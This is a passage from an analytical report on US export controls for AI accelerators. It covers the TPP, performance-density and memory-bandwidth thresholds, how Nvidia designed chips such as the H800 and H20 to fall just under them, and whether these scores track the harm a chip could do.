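| A100 | Data centres | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, with an exception |
| H100 | Data centres | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |

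The L4 and the RTX 4070 use the same die design and have nearly the same scores, but only the L4 is controlled. They are treated differently because Nvidia built and sold them for different markets, which can't be determined by measuring the chips. The V100 has a higher TPP than the L4 but is not controlled because its die is almost three times as large, which lowers its performance density.

Gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the RTX 4090, and data-centre chips in 3A090.b qualify for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. To use it for China, an exporter notifies BIS and waits 25 days while BIS and other agencies decide whether to object. Data-centre chips in 3A090.a do not qualify, so their exporters must apply for a licence.

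Putting a chip inside a larger machine does not avoid the control. One commenter argued that a civilian computer containing a single controlled chip should be exempt unless someone had put the chip there to evade the rule. BIS refused because exporters could then have avoided the limits by building chips into computers.

### The text now in force

BIS has left the formulas and thresholds largely unchanged since 2023. The January 2026 licensing rule uses the existing definition of TPP. In April, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) amended 3A090 but changed only a date. The November 2026 rule amended the same part of the regulations. Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes includes new duties for chip manufacturers and the repeal of an unenforced worldwide licensing scheme, but no change to the formulas or to the thresholds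 in the table of categories.

A company that manufactures chips for others may not know the chips' TPP, which depends on the design and the clock speed. Since January 2025, BIS has therefore required such manufacturers, and the companies that package chips for them, to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a. An approved or authorised designer can overcome the presumption by stating the chip's scores, or the manufacturer or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

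A factory can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the number its process can fit into a square millimetre. For the A100, at roughly 91 million per square millimetre, this gives 75 billion. The chip actually has about 54 billion, because real designs are less dense than the process allows. BIS accepts the overestimate because a chip whose estimate is below the limit is certain to be below it. In close cases, the factory can use the design file instead. The November rule gives some designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

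### The separate limit on high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed close to the processor. A limit on finished accelerators doesn't stop a Chinese company from designing its own, but a fast accelerator of its own design would still need fast memory. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to HBM sold separately. The limit is in 3A090.c:

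memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth / area of the package or stack

BIS controls memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre when the destination is Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A stack of HBM3, the generation the H100 uses, supplies 819 gigabytes per second from about 120 square millimetres, a density of nearly 7. A GDDR6 chip, used in many gaming cards, supplies about 64 gigabytes per second from a 168-square-millimetre package, a density of about 0.4. The limit therefore falls in a wide gap between HBM and ordinary memory.

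A seller can't avoid the control by relabelling the product, because it covers any memory above the limit, whether or not the memory meets the industry's HBM standard. The control does not cover memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. The HBM inside an H100 therefore needs no separate licence, and TPP and performance density determine the status of the whole chip. Memory attached to a logic chip that serves only as its interface is still controlled, so adding a token processor does not exempt HBM.

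### The January 2026 licensing limits for China

In January 2026, BIS introduced a case-by-case review for chip exports from the United States to China and Macau. Only chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second are eligible. DRAM is the type of memory that accelerators use. The total covers all of a chip's connections to DRAM, inside or outside its package, except those that run through links already counted as interconnect bandwidth.

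The 2023 thresholds remain in force alongside these limits. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 10,000 still needs a licence, but the exporter now has a better chance of getting one.

Memory bandwidth became part of a test for AI chips for the first time since the controls began. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP and performance density because they use the same processor. The H200 has faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes per second against 3,350, and only the new bandwidth limit captures this difference. Interconnect bandwidth also returned, but only as a figure that applicants must report, along with memory capacity and peak power consumption.

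Before shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that a chip's performance does not exceed the figures in the application. The laboratory chooses a sample from each batch and may have no financial interest in any party to the sale. Applicants must also explain any change to the model's specifications since its launch. These requirements are stricter than the ordinary procedure for classifying a chip, in which BIS accepts the manufacturer's highest advertised rate.

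The regulation expresses the 50% cap on shipments in aggregate TPP, but every unit of a given product has the same TPP, so for a single product the cap works as a count of chips. The cap grows with American sales, so it limits China's share of a product but sets no fixed limit on the computing power China can buy.

BIS gives no calculation for either 21,000 or 6,500. It describes the policy as covering "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents, as well as less advanced chips", and gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The published specifications fit the limits closely:

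| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 |
| January 2026 limit | 21,000 | 6,500 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The MI325X is within 0.4% of the TPP limit, while Nvidia's next-generation B200 is well above both limits. BIS almost certainly based the limits on these products. The 2022 limits look like they were based on the A100, since the processing threshold is 4% below its score and the bandwidth threshold equals its bandwidth.

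BIS probably could not have derived a limit for a single chip from a level of danger. It would have had to decide how much computing power a dangerous project needs and then divide by the number of chips the buyer might have, but the limit does not restrict that number.

BIS also stated a relative aim, which was to keep the destination's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A limit just above an older generation of products is a reasonable choice for that aim, but it becomes outdated when American companies release faster chips, even if the danger from an H200 in China stays the same. BIS restricted the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so a manufacturer can't design a new chip to fit under 21,000 and expect the same treatment.

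## How chips were designed around the thresholds

After BIS publishes its thresholds, a designer can lower a chip's TPP or performance density by disabling circuits, slowing them down or spreading them over more silicon. Nvidia did this repeatedly for the Chinese market. It could sell every product in the table below without a licence at launch, and each one fell below a threshold that the company's standard model met.

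| Chip | Sold in China | Limit | Chip's figure | Standard model's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 to October 2023 | Interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second | 400 | A100: 600 |
| H800 | March to October 2023 | Interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second | 400 | H100: 900 |
| RTX 4090D | From January 2024 | TPP of 4,800 | 4,708 | RTX 4090: 5,285 |
| L2 | From 2024 | TPP of 1,600 | 1,544 | L4: 1,940 |
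| L20 | From 2024 | Performance density of 3.2 | 3.14 | L40: 4.8 |
| H20 | Early 2024 to April 2025 | TPP of 2,400 | 2,368 | H100: 15,832 |

The figures come from Nvidia's specifications or are calculated from them. Redesigning a chip counts as gaming only if the harm the chip can do has not fallen along with its score, and these chips differ a good deal in that respect.

### The A800 and H800

The 2022 rule exempted any chip with an interconnect bandwidth below 600 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia cut the A100's bandwidth to 400 and sold the result as the A800. A few months later it cut the H100's bandwidth from 900 to 400 and called that chip the H800. Both chips kept the 16-bit arithmetic speed of the originals. Nvidia could therefore export the H800 to China freely, even though its TPP was 15,832, more than three times the processing threshold of 4,800.

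The slower links were still a handicap, though a manageable one. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and, according to its technical report, assigned 20 of the 132 groups of cores on each chip to communication. This left about 15% fewer cores for arithmetic.

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, estimated that hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s were shipped to China (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023, *Wafer Wars*). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had acted legally. BIS closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping interconnect bandwidth from the test, when the A800 had been on sale for about eleven months and the H800 for about seven. Without the bandwidth condition, TPP alone was enough to capture both chips, although officials said the new density threshold would capture them, according to Export Compliance Daily.

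### Many small chips in place of one

The Bureau of Industry and Security added a performance density limit so that buyers could not replace a restricted chip with several smaller ones. Eight of Nvidia's L4 chips, for example, have a combined TPP of 15,520, almost as much as one H100. The L4 is subject to export controls only because of the density limit.

Patel and colleagues were surprised that the L4 was controlled, since they considered it much weaker than anything even supporters of tough controls wanted to restrict. Eight L4s would indeed be a poor substitute for one H100 in training a large model, because they have less total memory bandwidth and no dedicated high-speed links to other chips. Because BIS had dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion, it could no longer distinguish small chips that work well together from those that don't.

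In practice, the density limit makes uncontrolled computing power more expensive in silicon. A data-centre chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 escapes control only if its density is below 3.2. Matching an H100 with such chips takes at least

15,832 / 3.2 ≈ 4,950 square millimetres

of advanced silicon, about six times the area of the H100's own die. The L2, which uses the same die design as the L4 and has a density of 5.2, avoids the density test because its TPP of 1,544 is below the minimum of 1,600.

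### The RTX 4090D

Gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt whatever their density, so Nvidia only had to lower the RTX 4090's TPP to free it from control. It switched off about 11% of the card's cores, which lowered the TPP from 5,285 to 4,708. Nvidia announced the new card, the RTX 4090D, about ten weeks after BIS released the 2023 rule and priced it the same in China as the original. It sold the card for roughly a year and then replaced it with the RTX 5090D, which has a TPP of about 4,750.

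BIS did not change the threshold. This is a mild case, because the buyer got a card with about 11% less computing power and the possible harm presumably fell by a similar amount. A bigger problem is that a gaming card can become more useful for AI without any change in its TPP, which measures each card alone. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites reporting that Chinese companies use RTX 4090s for AI. Nvidia's software prevents these cards from exchanging data directly, but in 2024 a startup released a modified version of the software that allows it.

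### The H20

In October 2023, Patel and colleagues predicted that Nvidia could not design around the new limits. They thought the density rule would force the company back to something like the V100, a chip from 2017, and that adding blank silicon would not help. Within weeks, news reports described the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits.

The limits left room for it because density falls as the die grows. At a TPP just under 2,400, the die area that brings density down to 3.2 is

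2,400 / 3.2 = 750 square millimetres

and any larger die keeps the chip out of control. Nvidia already had a suitable design, since the H100's die measures 814 square millimetres. It limited the peak arithmetic rate to 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 15% of the H100's:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 / 814 = 2.91

Patel and colleagues were wrong about the silicon, because disabled circuits on an advanced die still count towards its area. Their prediction about computing power was nearly right, since the H20's TPP is only 18% higher than the V100's. The forecast failed mainly because they expected a chip with so little computing power to run large models badly.

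The H20 runs language models well because its memory is fast. It transfers 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the V100 and 3,350 for the H100. BIS had stopped limiting interconnect bandwidth, so the H20's is 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's and more than twice the H800's. Somala reports in *Ban the H20* that the H20 generates up to 20% more text per second than the H100 when serving few users at once, roughly in line with its 19% higher memory bandwidth. With few users, a chip spends most of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so faster arithmetic helps little.

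Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Somala quotes. Most of them probably went to China. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, warned that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million, worth $16 billion.

BIS stopped the sales that month without changing the thresholds. It told Nvidia directly that it now needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. BIS cited an older rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers, which also applies to chips below the 3A090 thresholds. IFP had calculated that the three buyers could obey that rule only by spreading their order over about 500 data centres, each with fewer than about 2,700 H20s. The government changed course in July, when Nvidia said officials had promised to grant licences.

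### What the extra silicon costs

An H20 uses about as much advanced silicon as an H100 but does about 15% of the arithmetic. At the H100's performance density, the H20's TPP of 2,368 would need about 122 square millimetres. A standard wafer holds roughly 63 dies of 814 square millimetres or 520 of 122. At an illustrative $17,000 per processed wafer, the silicon costs about $270 for each large die and $33 for each small one, ignoring defects. The difference of roughly $240 is about 2% of the H20's price, which is roughly $12,300 based on IFP's figures.

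The manufacturer loses much more in sales. Sixty-three good dies bring in about $775,000 as H20s, but would bring in $1.9 million as H100s at an assumed $30,000 each. Nvidia made H20s despite this difference, which matters only when production capacity is scarce. IFP argues that it was, and that every H20 took the place of a better chip for an American or allied buyer.

Buyers also pay for the wasted silicon. To match one H100's peak arithmetic, a company needs 6.7 H20s, which would cost about $82,000 and draw nearly four times as much power as one H100. This deters companies from training large models on H20s, though one with enough money and electricity can still do it. It hardly deters buyers who want the chips for inference, because an H20 can match or beat an H100 at some inference tasks.

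The deterrent also depends on the price of the finished chip. An extra $240 would matter a great deal for a $500 product but matters little for one that sells for $12,300. BIS set the density limit in TPP per square millimetre, so the penalty in dollars changes with wafer prices and with what customers will pay.

### Chips made for undisclosed customers

Chinese companies can also design their own chips and have them made abroad by foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs. The US rules reach foreign foundries because they use American technology. According to IFP, Huawei obtained more than two million advanced dies from TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, by ordering through shell companies. This is concealment rather than gaming, because the orders hid the buyer's identity.

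Before 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the thresholds too, which left foundries with no guidance on those orders. A customer could also order a die that looked harmless and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Some contracts barred foundries from examining the design file, and even a foundry that could read it might struggle to work out the chip's performance.

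BIS responded in January 2025 by presuming that advanced logic chips are controlled, which reversed the burden of proof. It named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, that can vouch for their own chips. Other designers could qualify for temporary "authorised" status if they were based in Taiwan or certain allied countries, had no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and gave the foundry information about themselves to pass on to BIS.

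The transistor count can also overcome the presumption. It tracks danger less closely than TPP does, but a foundry and a packaging company can check it together. Used alone, the count would catch many harmless products. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, about three times the initial limit of 30 billion. Apple avoids this problem because it has approved status, but a small designer in a country outside the favoured group has a harder time.

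In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised. According to Morrison Foerster, foundries must also presume that these designers' chips were meant for data centres, which rules out the exemption for gaming chips unless they can rebut that second presumption. The Korean trade reporter 이 (2026) writes in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, and describes fears that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies will lose business.

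### Were the thresholds futile?

Gupta and colleagues call the thresholds a game of whack-a-mole. Their main evidence is Hunyuan-Large, a model that Tencent released in November 2024 and says it trained on H20s. Tencent used 16-bit arithmetic, software that splits the model across many chips, and a design that activates only part of the model for each piece of text. Gupta and colleagues argue that such techniques let companies sidestep a limit on TPP, because better software makes weak chips more useful.

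The case shows that a company can train a strong model on H20s, but the limit may still have made a difference. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, although its peak arithmetic rate is less than a sixth of the H100's. IFP calculates that Tencent would have needed at least four months to train Hunyuan-Large without exceeding the supercomputer limit. The same number of H100s, used equally well, would have taken under three weeks. American companies can use the same software techniques on better chips, so those techniques don't by themselves close the gap.

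Gupta and colleagues also found that Tencent had used A100s and H100s for other models. Companies can get such chips by stockpiling before a rule takes effect, renting them abroad or buying smuggled ones. None of these methods depends on where BIS sets the TPP threshold, so they are evidence of weak enforcement and narrow scope.

Each new limit led to a new product just below it, but the products became much weaker at training. The best Nvidia data-centre chip that China could buy without a licence had a TPP of 15,832 in mid-2023 and 2,368 a year later, a fall of 85%. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, and IFP quotes this remark in defence of the controls.

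IFP attributes the H20 to slow updating and the lack of a memory limit, and the record supports both complaints. BIS took eleven months to respond to the A800 and more than a year to respond to the H20, even though researchers had recognised by mid-2024 that inference chips would matter for developing leading models. The April 2025 letter shows that BIS could act quickly without rewriting the rule once it decided to act.

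IFP suggested that BIS either control any data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory that would need a licence if sold separately, or add memory bandwidth as a third measure alongside TPP and density. The first option would have covered the H20, but probably also the V100, whose early high-bandwidth memory appears to exceed the limit. A bandwidth threshold would be easier to adjust but would give designers a new number to stay under. In August 2025, four months after the H20 letter, Nvidia replaced the RTX 5090D with a version that had a quarter less memory bandwidth. The timing suggests that the company was already designing to the new limit.

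BIS has since limited memory bandwidth in its January 2026 licensing policy, but not in the thresholds that determine whether a chip needs a licence.

Chip companies object that moving the thresholds punishes them for obeying the law. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025, largely for H20 stock and supply commitments it could no longer use. Companies commenting on the 2022 rule had already asked for more consultation and longer notice. BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. IFP says Huawei did this with high-bandwidth memory, buying a year's supply after plans to control it leaked almost six months early.

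The objection is strongest for chips that BIS meant to allow. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2023 that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, except the most powerful ones. But she had warned earlier that month that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold in a way that enabled AI, the government would control it the next day. Nvidia therefore had little reason to be surprised when BIS acted against a chip that came within 1.4% of the TPP limit. It had more reason to complain about unpredictability, since officials restricted the H20 in April 2025 and promised licences for it in July.

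A licence doesn't remove that uncertainty either. In November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H20 and H200) to China, after sales of $2.4 billion in the latest quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). The halt raised doubts about the licensing agreement between Washington and Beijing (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

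The H800 is the clearest case of gaming, judged by whether harm fell with the score, because it lost little of its value for training. The H20 is a mixed case because it was far worse than the H100 at training, which BIS had set out to restrict in 2023, but better at some of the inference work that became important while it was on sale.

### A small change at the threshold

A chip company can pick a score and build a chip to match, but a chemical company could not lower a gas's ODP this way.

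The reward for a slightly lower score is also much greater under a threshold than under a weighted cap. If a weighted cap allowed a buyer chips with a total TPP of 1 million, the buyer could have 416 chips with a TPP of 2,400 or 422 H20s with a TPP of 2,368, so lowering the score by 32 points would gain six chips. Under the actual rule, a version of the H20 with a TPP of 2,400 would have required at least advance notice to BIS for every buyer in China. The H20 itself required none, and three companies ordered 1.3 million of them.

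## Whether a chip's score tracks the harm it could do

BIS controls AI chips because of what buyers might do with them, but total processing performance (TPP) measures only how fast a chip can multiply and add. Anyone who treats the score as a sign of danger assumes that chips with a higher TPP do more useful AI work, that more useful work produces more capable AI, and that more capable AI does more harm. Each assumption is partly true. How much the exceptions matter depends on which harm the controls are meant to prevent.

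### Which harm?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is concerned with what particular governments would do. Its November 2026 rule lists military and intelligence uses of AI, including weapons development, cyber-disruption and "algorithmic theft". On this view, an H200 chip in an American laboratory does no harm.

Many supporters of the controls care more about keeping a technical lead. The Institute for Progress describes the aim of US policy as the largest possible lead in total computing power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes computing power as the main measure of competition between the United States and China. It describes a belief among strategists that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work, will dominate for a century. The AI company Anthropic, which competes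 with Chinese developers, combines the two concerns. It wants the United States to control where advanced chips go so that rivals cannot turn AI into a weapon. If the harm is a smaller American lead, selling an H200 to a Chinese online shop that uses it only to sell clothes is still harmful, because the sale adds to China's total computing power.

Others fear a catastrophe that could start anywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people before it is safe to do so. On this view, a large cluster of chips in Texas would be as dangerous as one in Shenzhen.

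The China analyst Paul Triolo asks whether the controls have outgrown their purpose (Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*). Officials first presented them as strict limits on a few technologies critical to national security, but he argues that they now cover large parts of the chip industry. If he is right, a chip can exceed a threshold without posing much of the danger that first justified the rule.

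### From score to useful work

TPP predicts a chip's performance on some kinds of AI work much better than on others. Arithmetic speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (Atmer, Yao and colleagues, 2025) treats the two stages of inference separately. Arithmetic speed limits "prefill", when the chip processes the user's prompt, and memory bandwidth limits "decoding", when it writes the answer.

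The difference comes from how often the chip can reuse each parameter it fetches. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, and it uses each one in only one multiplication and one addition. During prefill, the chip already has the whole prompt, so it can fetch a parameter once and apply it to thousands of tokens.

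Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in all. An H100 fetches 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it needs 70 / 3,350 seconds, or about 21 milliseconds, to read the model once. The arithmetic for one token comes to 140 billion operations, which the chip can do in 0.07 milliseconds. Its arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. The H200 has the same processor and faster memory:

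| | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Time to process a 2,000-token prompt (milliseconds) | 141 | 141 |
| Time to write one token for one user (milliseconds) | 21 | 15 |

These are best-case times calculated from the chips' peak rates. The H200 writes 43% faster than the H100 with an identical score.

A chip that serves many users at once can use each fetched parameter for all of them. On these figures, an H100 would need about 300 simultaneous users before arithmetic became the bottleneck. But the chip also has to store and reread a record of each user's conversation, and an 80-gigabyte H100 has only 10 gigabytes left for those records after loading the model. So memory often remains the bottleneck even on a busy chip. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a chip built around faster memory, points out that models that reason at length before answering make this worse because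 they write far more tokens.

TPP has also become a poorer guide to decoding over time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, by MIT researchers, covers 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released since the mid-2000s. Their 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about elevenfold in five years and memory bandwidth less than threefold. Most of the increase in TPP therefore doesn't make a single answer reach a user any sooner.

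### Designing a better predictor

The most direct test of the formulas is *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, by the Princeton computer architects Ning and Wentzlaff (2025). They identified which chip features the rules limit, searched possible compliant designs, and estimated how fast each could run large language models. The best compliant designs beat a restricted chip by 4% in prefill and 27% in decoding.

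A regulator relying on the thresholds would therefore have ranked those chips in the wrong order for both stages of inference. The gap is much larger in decoding because the limits mainly restrict arithmetic, so a designer can still devote money and chip area to moving data.

Ning and Wentzlaff also looked for measures that predict performance better than TPP. Chips with the same TPP can differ widely in how fast they run a model. When they added limits on features of the chip's architecture, the spread in performance was up to 42.4 times narrower than with theoretical arithmetic speed alone.

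The L4 needs a licence and the nearly identical RTX 4070 does not, because the rules test whether a manufacturer designed or marketed a chip for data centres. Regulators could replace that test with one based on architectural features. They could also define a type of gaming chip that is inherently poor at AI, so that manufacturers could keep improving graphics without approaching a limit.

The 42.4 figure is the best case, and it applies to inference, not training. It also describes designs not yet optimised against the new measure. If BIS adopted a combined metric, companies would search for the fastest design it allowed, just as Ning and Wentzlaff did with the existing rules. They would probably gain less by doing so, because there is little to gain from choosing among chips with the same score when their performance varies little.

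### Processors caught by accident

TPP can also overstate a chip's usefulness. A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's ordinary software. BIS did not name CPUs among the types of chip it meant 3A090 to cover, although it did name them in the separate, milder control 3A991.p. A CPU that exceeds the thresholds still needs a licence. CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products and found that 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs appeared to require advance notice to BIS before export to China. Three Tachyum CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full licence.

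These processors cross the thresholds because their designers added circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks. Manufacturers rarely publish a CPU's operations per second, so CSET multiplied the operations each core can do per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. The choice of clock speed can decide the result. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, each capable of 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, and its two dies cover roughly 1,530 square millimetres:

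| Clock speed used | TPP | Performance density | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1.9 billion cycles per second | 1,992 | 1.3 | Not in 3A090 |
| Boost on all cores, 2.9 billion | 3,041 | 2.0 | 3A090.b |

CSET used the boost speed where it could, in line with the rule's requirement of a theoretical maximum, but noted that BIS had not settled whether to do so for CPUs. CSET's method also assumes perfect cooling and no delay in fetching data. The second assumption especially overstates what a CPU can do, because the Xeon's memory supplies only about 360 gigabytes per second, against 900 for the uncontrolled V100. The H20 has eleven times the Xeon's memory bandwidth but a lower TPP, and it needed no notice at launch.

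CPUs run some AI models, so exempting them would weaken BIS's controls somewhat. Alibaba Cloud advertises Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for inference, and the South Korean company Naver has moved some applications to them. A Chinese company that shifts inference to CPUs can also free its scarce AI chips for training. But CSET expects Intel to avoid the control easily by disabling the matrix circuits in chips for China, as it once disabled another feature in a consumer processor. A CPU without those circuits still works for ordinary computing. The greater harm may be that Chinese buyers, fearing further restrictions, switch to domestic CPUs. China provided 27% of Intel's revenue in 2023.

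### From useful work to capability

More computing power does make models more capable, but with diminishing returns. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured the relation by putting 179 models on a common scale. Any single test soon becomes too easy, so they combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests and estimated both how hard each test was and how capable each model was. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on the resulting scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65. They then related capability, *C*, to the number of operations used in training, *F*:

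*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The constant *k* describes how much capability extra computing power adds, and *b* describes the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models of different sizes within three families, each trained by the same method, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Training with ten times as many operations therefore adds about 0.39 to capability, just over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

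Better algorithms raised *b* among leading models by 0.297 a year. A developer can turn that gain into a saving by training a model of unchanged capability with less computing power, and the saving is

e<sup>0.297 / 0.168</sup> ≈ 6

so the operations needed for a given capability fall about sixfold each year. The estimate is very uncertain. Depending on the model family used to calculate *k*, the range runs from no saving at all to fiftyfold. The formula also assumes that better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

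A fixed threshold therefore permits more capable models each year. By the central estimate, a company that uses the same 10,000 chips, each just below a threshold, for three months every year could after three years train a model that would have taken about 200 times as many chips at the start. BIS has kept its threshold at 4,800 since October 2022. To offset a sixfold annual gain, it would have had to cut the threshold to 800 after one year and about 130 after two, which is below the TPP of roughly 280 for the AI circuits in a 2023 iPhone.

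The threshold made capability more expensive but did not cap it, because buyers could use more chips. Matching an H100's arithmetic with H20s cost about 2.7 times as much at the prices used earlier. If better algorithms brought a sixfold gain each year, they would offset that extra cost in about seven months.

Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, counting the later stages of training (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 performs 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that peak, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would keep about 53,000 such chips busy for a year. The 1.3 million H20s that three Chinese companies ordered could in principle have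 finished it in two weeks, if the companies had been able to link them all.

The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since smaller unmonitored clusters may soon be able to train dangerous models. A reply pointed out that because the disclosure said "most", Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. Computing power also matters before the final training run, because researchers need it to test the algorithms that let later runs use less of it. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, but still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

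Developers have also found ways to improve models after pretraining, the stage that has traditionally used most of the arithmetic. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and researchers measure its errors as "loss". Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and software rewards good attempts. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, a gain of this size would have required about 80 times as much training compute if the algorithms had stayed the same.

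Reinforcement learning weakens the strongest argument for TPP, that it predicts training speed. The model has to generate its attempts during training, so much of the work is decoding, which depends on memory bandwidth. Somala similarly argues that AI systems that carry out research need inference to reason and training to run their experiments, so a country with more inference capacity can run more of these systems at once.

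The pace of progress has changed too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best capability scores have risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. More recently, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models, measured on its own computer code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. The figures alone don't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs. But a regulator who had used the earlier trend to choose a threshold would have expected much slower progress.

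Algorithmic progress is less of a problem if the harm is the United States losing its lead over China in AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that techniques for training models more cheaply usually help the developers of the largest models too. If an American company has ten times as much computing power as a Chinese one and both adopt the same technique, the ratio is still ten. But if the danger is a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the American company's lead offers no protection once the Chinese company can train such a model.

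### From capability to harm

The harm a chip does depends on the task someone gives it, whereas CFC-11 that reaches the air damages the ozone layer through chemistry, without any further human decision. BIS acknowledges this dependence by exempting commercial recommender systems, which online shops use to suggest products, from its limit on data centres.

A chip's likely task depends on its buyer, so the buyer can affect the expected harm more than the score does. Suppose, for illustration, that an H200 has a 1% chance of being used for weapons research if sold to a university and a 50% chance if sold to a military contractor. The expected harm is fifty times greater with the contractor, while the H200's TPP is less than seven times the H20's. BIS can refuse a licence to a risky buyer, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls do not stop that buyer from combining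 weaker chips to do the same work.

Some of the harms BIS names need little AI. American laboratories designed the warheads in today's US arsenal on computers slower than a modern laptop. Simulations of explosions and airflow have traditionally relied on 64-bit arithmetic, which rarely affects TPP because exporters use the bit length that gives the highest product of speed and bit length. In 2025 AMD's best data-centre chip performed 64-bit arithmetic almost 63 times as fast as Nvidia's, although their 16-bit speeds differed by only 12%, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. An older US control on computers counts 64-bit arithmetic, so BIS does not depend on TPP to catch machines built for these simulations.

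Harm may also rise in jumps as models improve. A slightly stronger model could let a criminal into a bank's systems by finding a software flaw that a weaker one would miss. If the bank uses the stronger model to find the flaw first, the extra capability reduces harm, but the chip's TPP is the same in either case.

### Measuring a lead

If the harm is a smaller American lead, regulators can skip much of this reasoning, because they want to compare computing power itself. The researchers at MIT calculated the ratio of the highest TPP available in the United States to the highest that Nvidia could export under each policy. Under the rules in force in 2025, the ratio was 23.6, comparing Nvidia's B300 with its H20. Allowing exports of the H200 reduces it to 3.54, the same as under the 2022 rule, when Nvidia could sell the H800. The ratio for TPP per dollar falls from 5.16 to 2.57.

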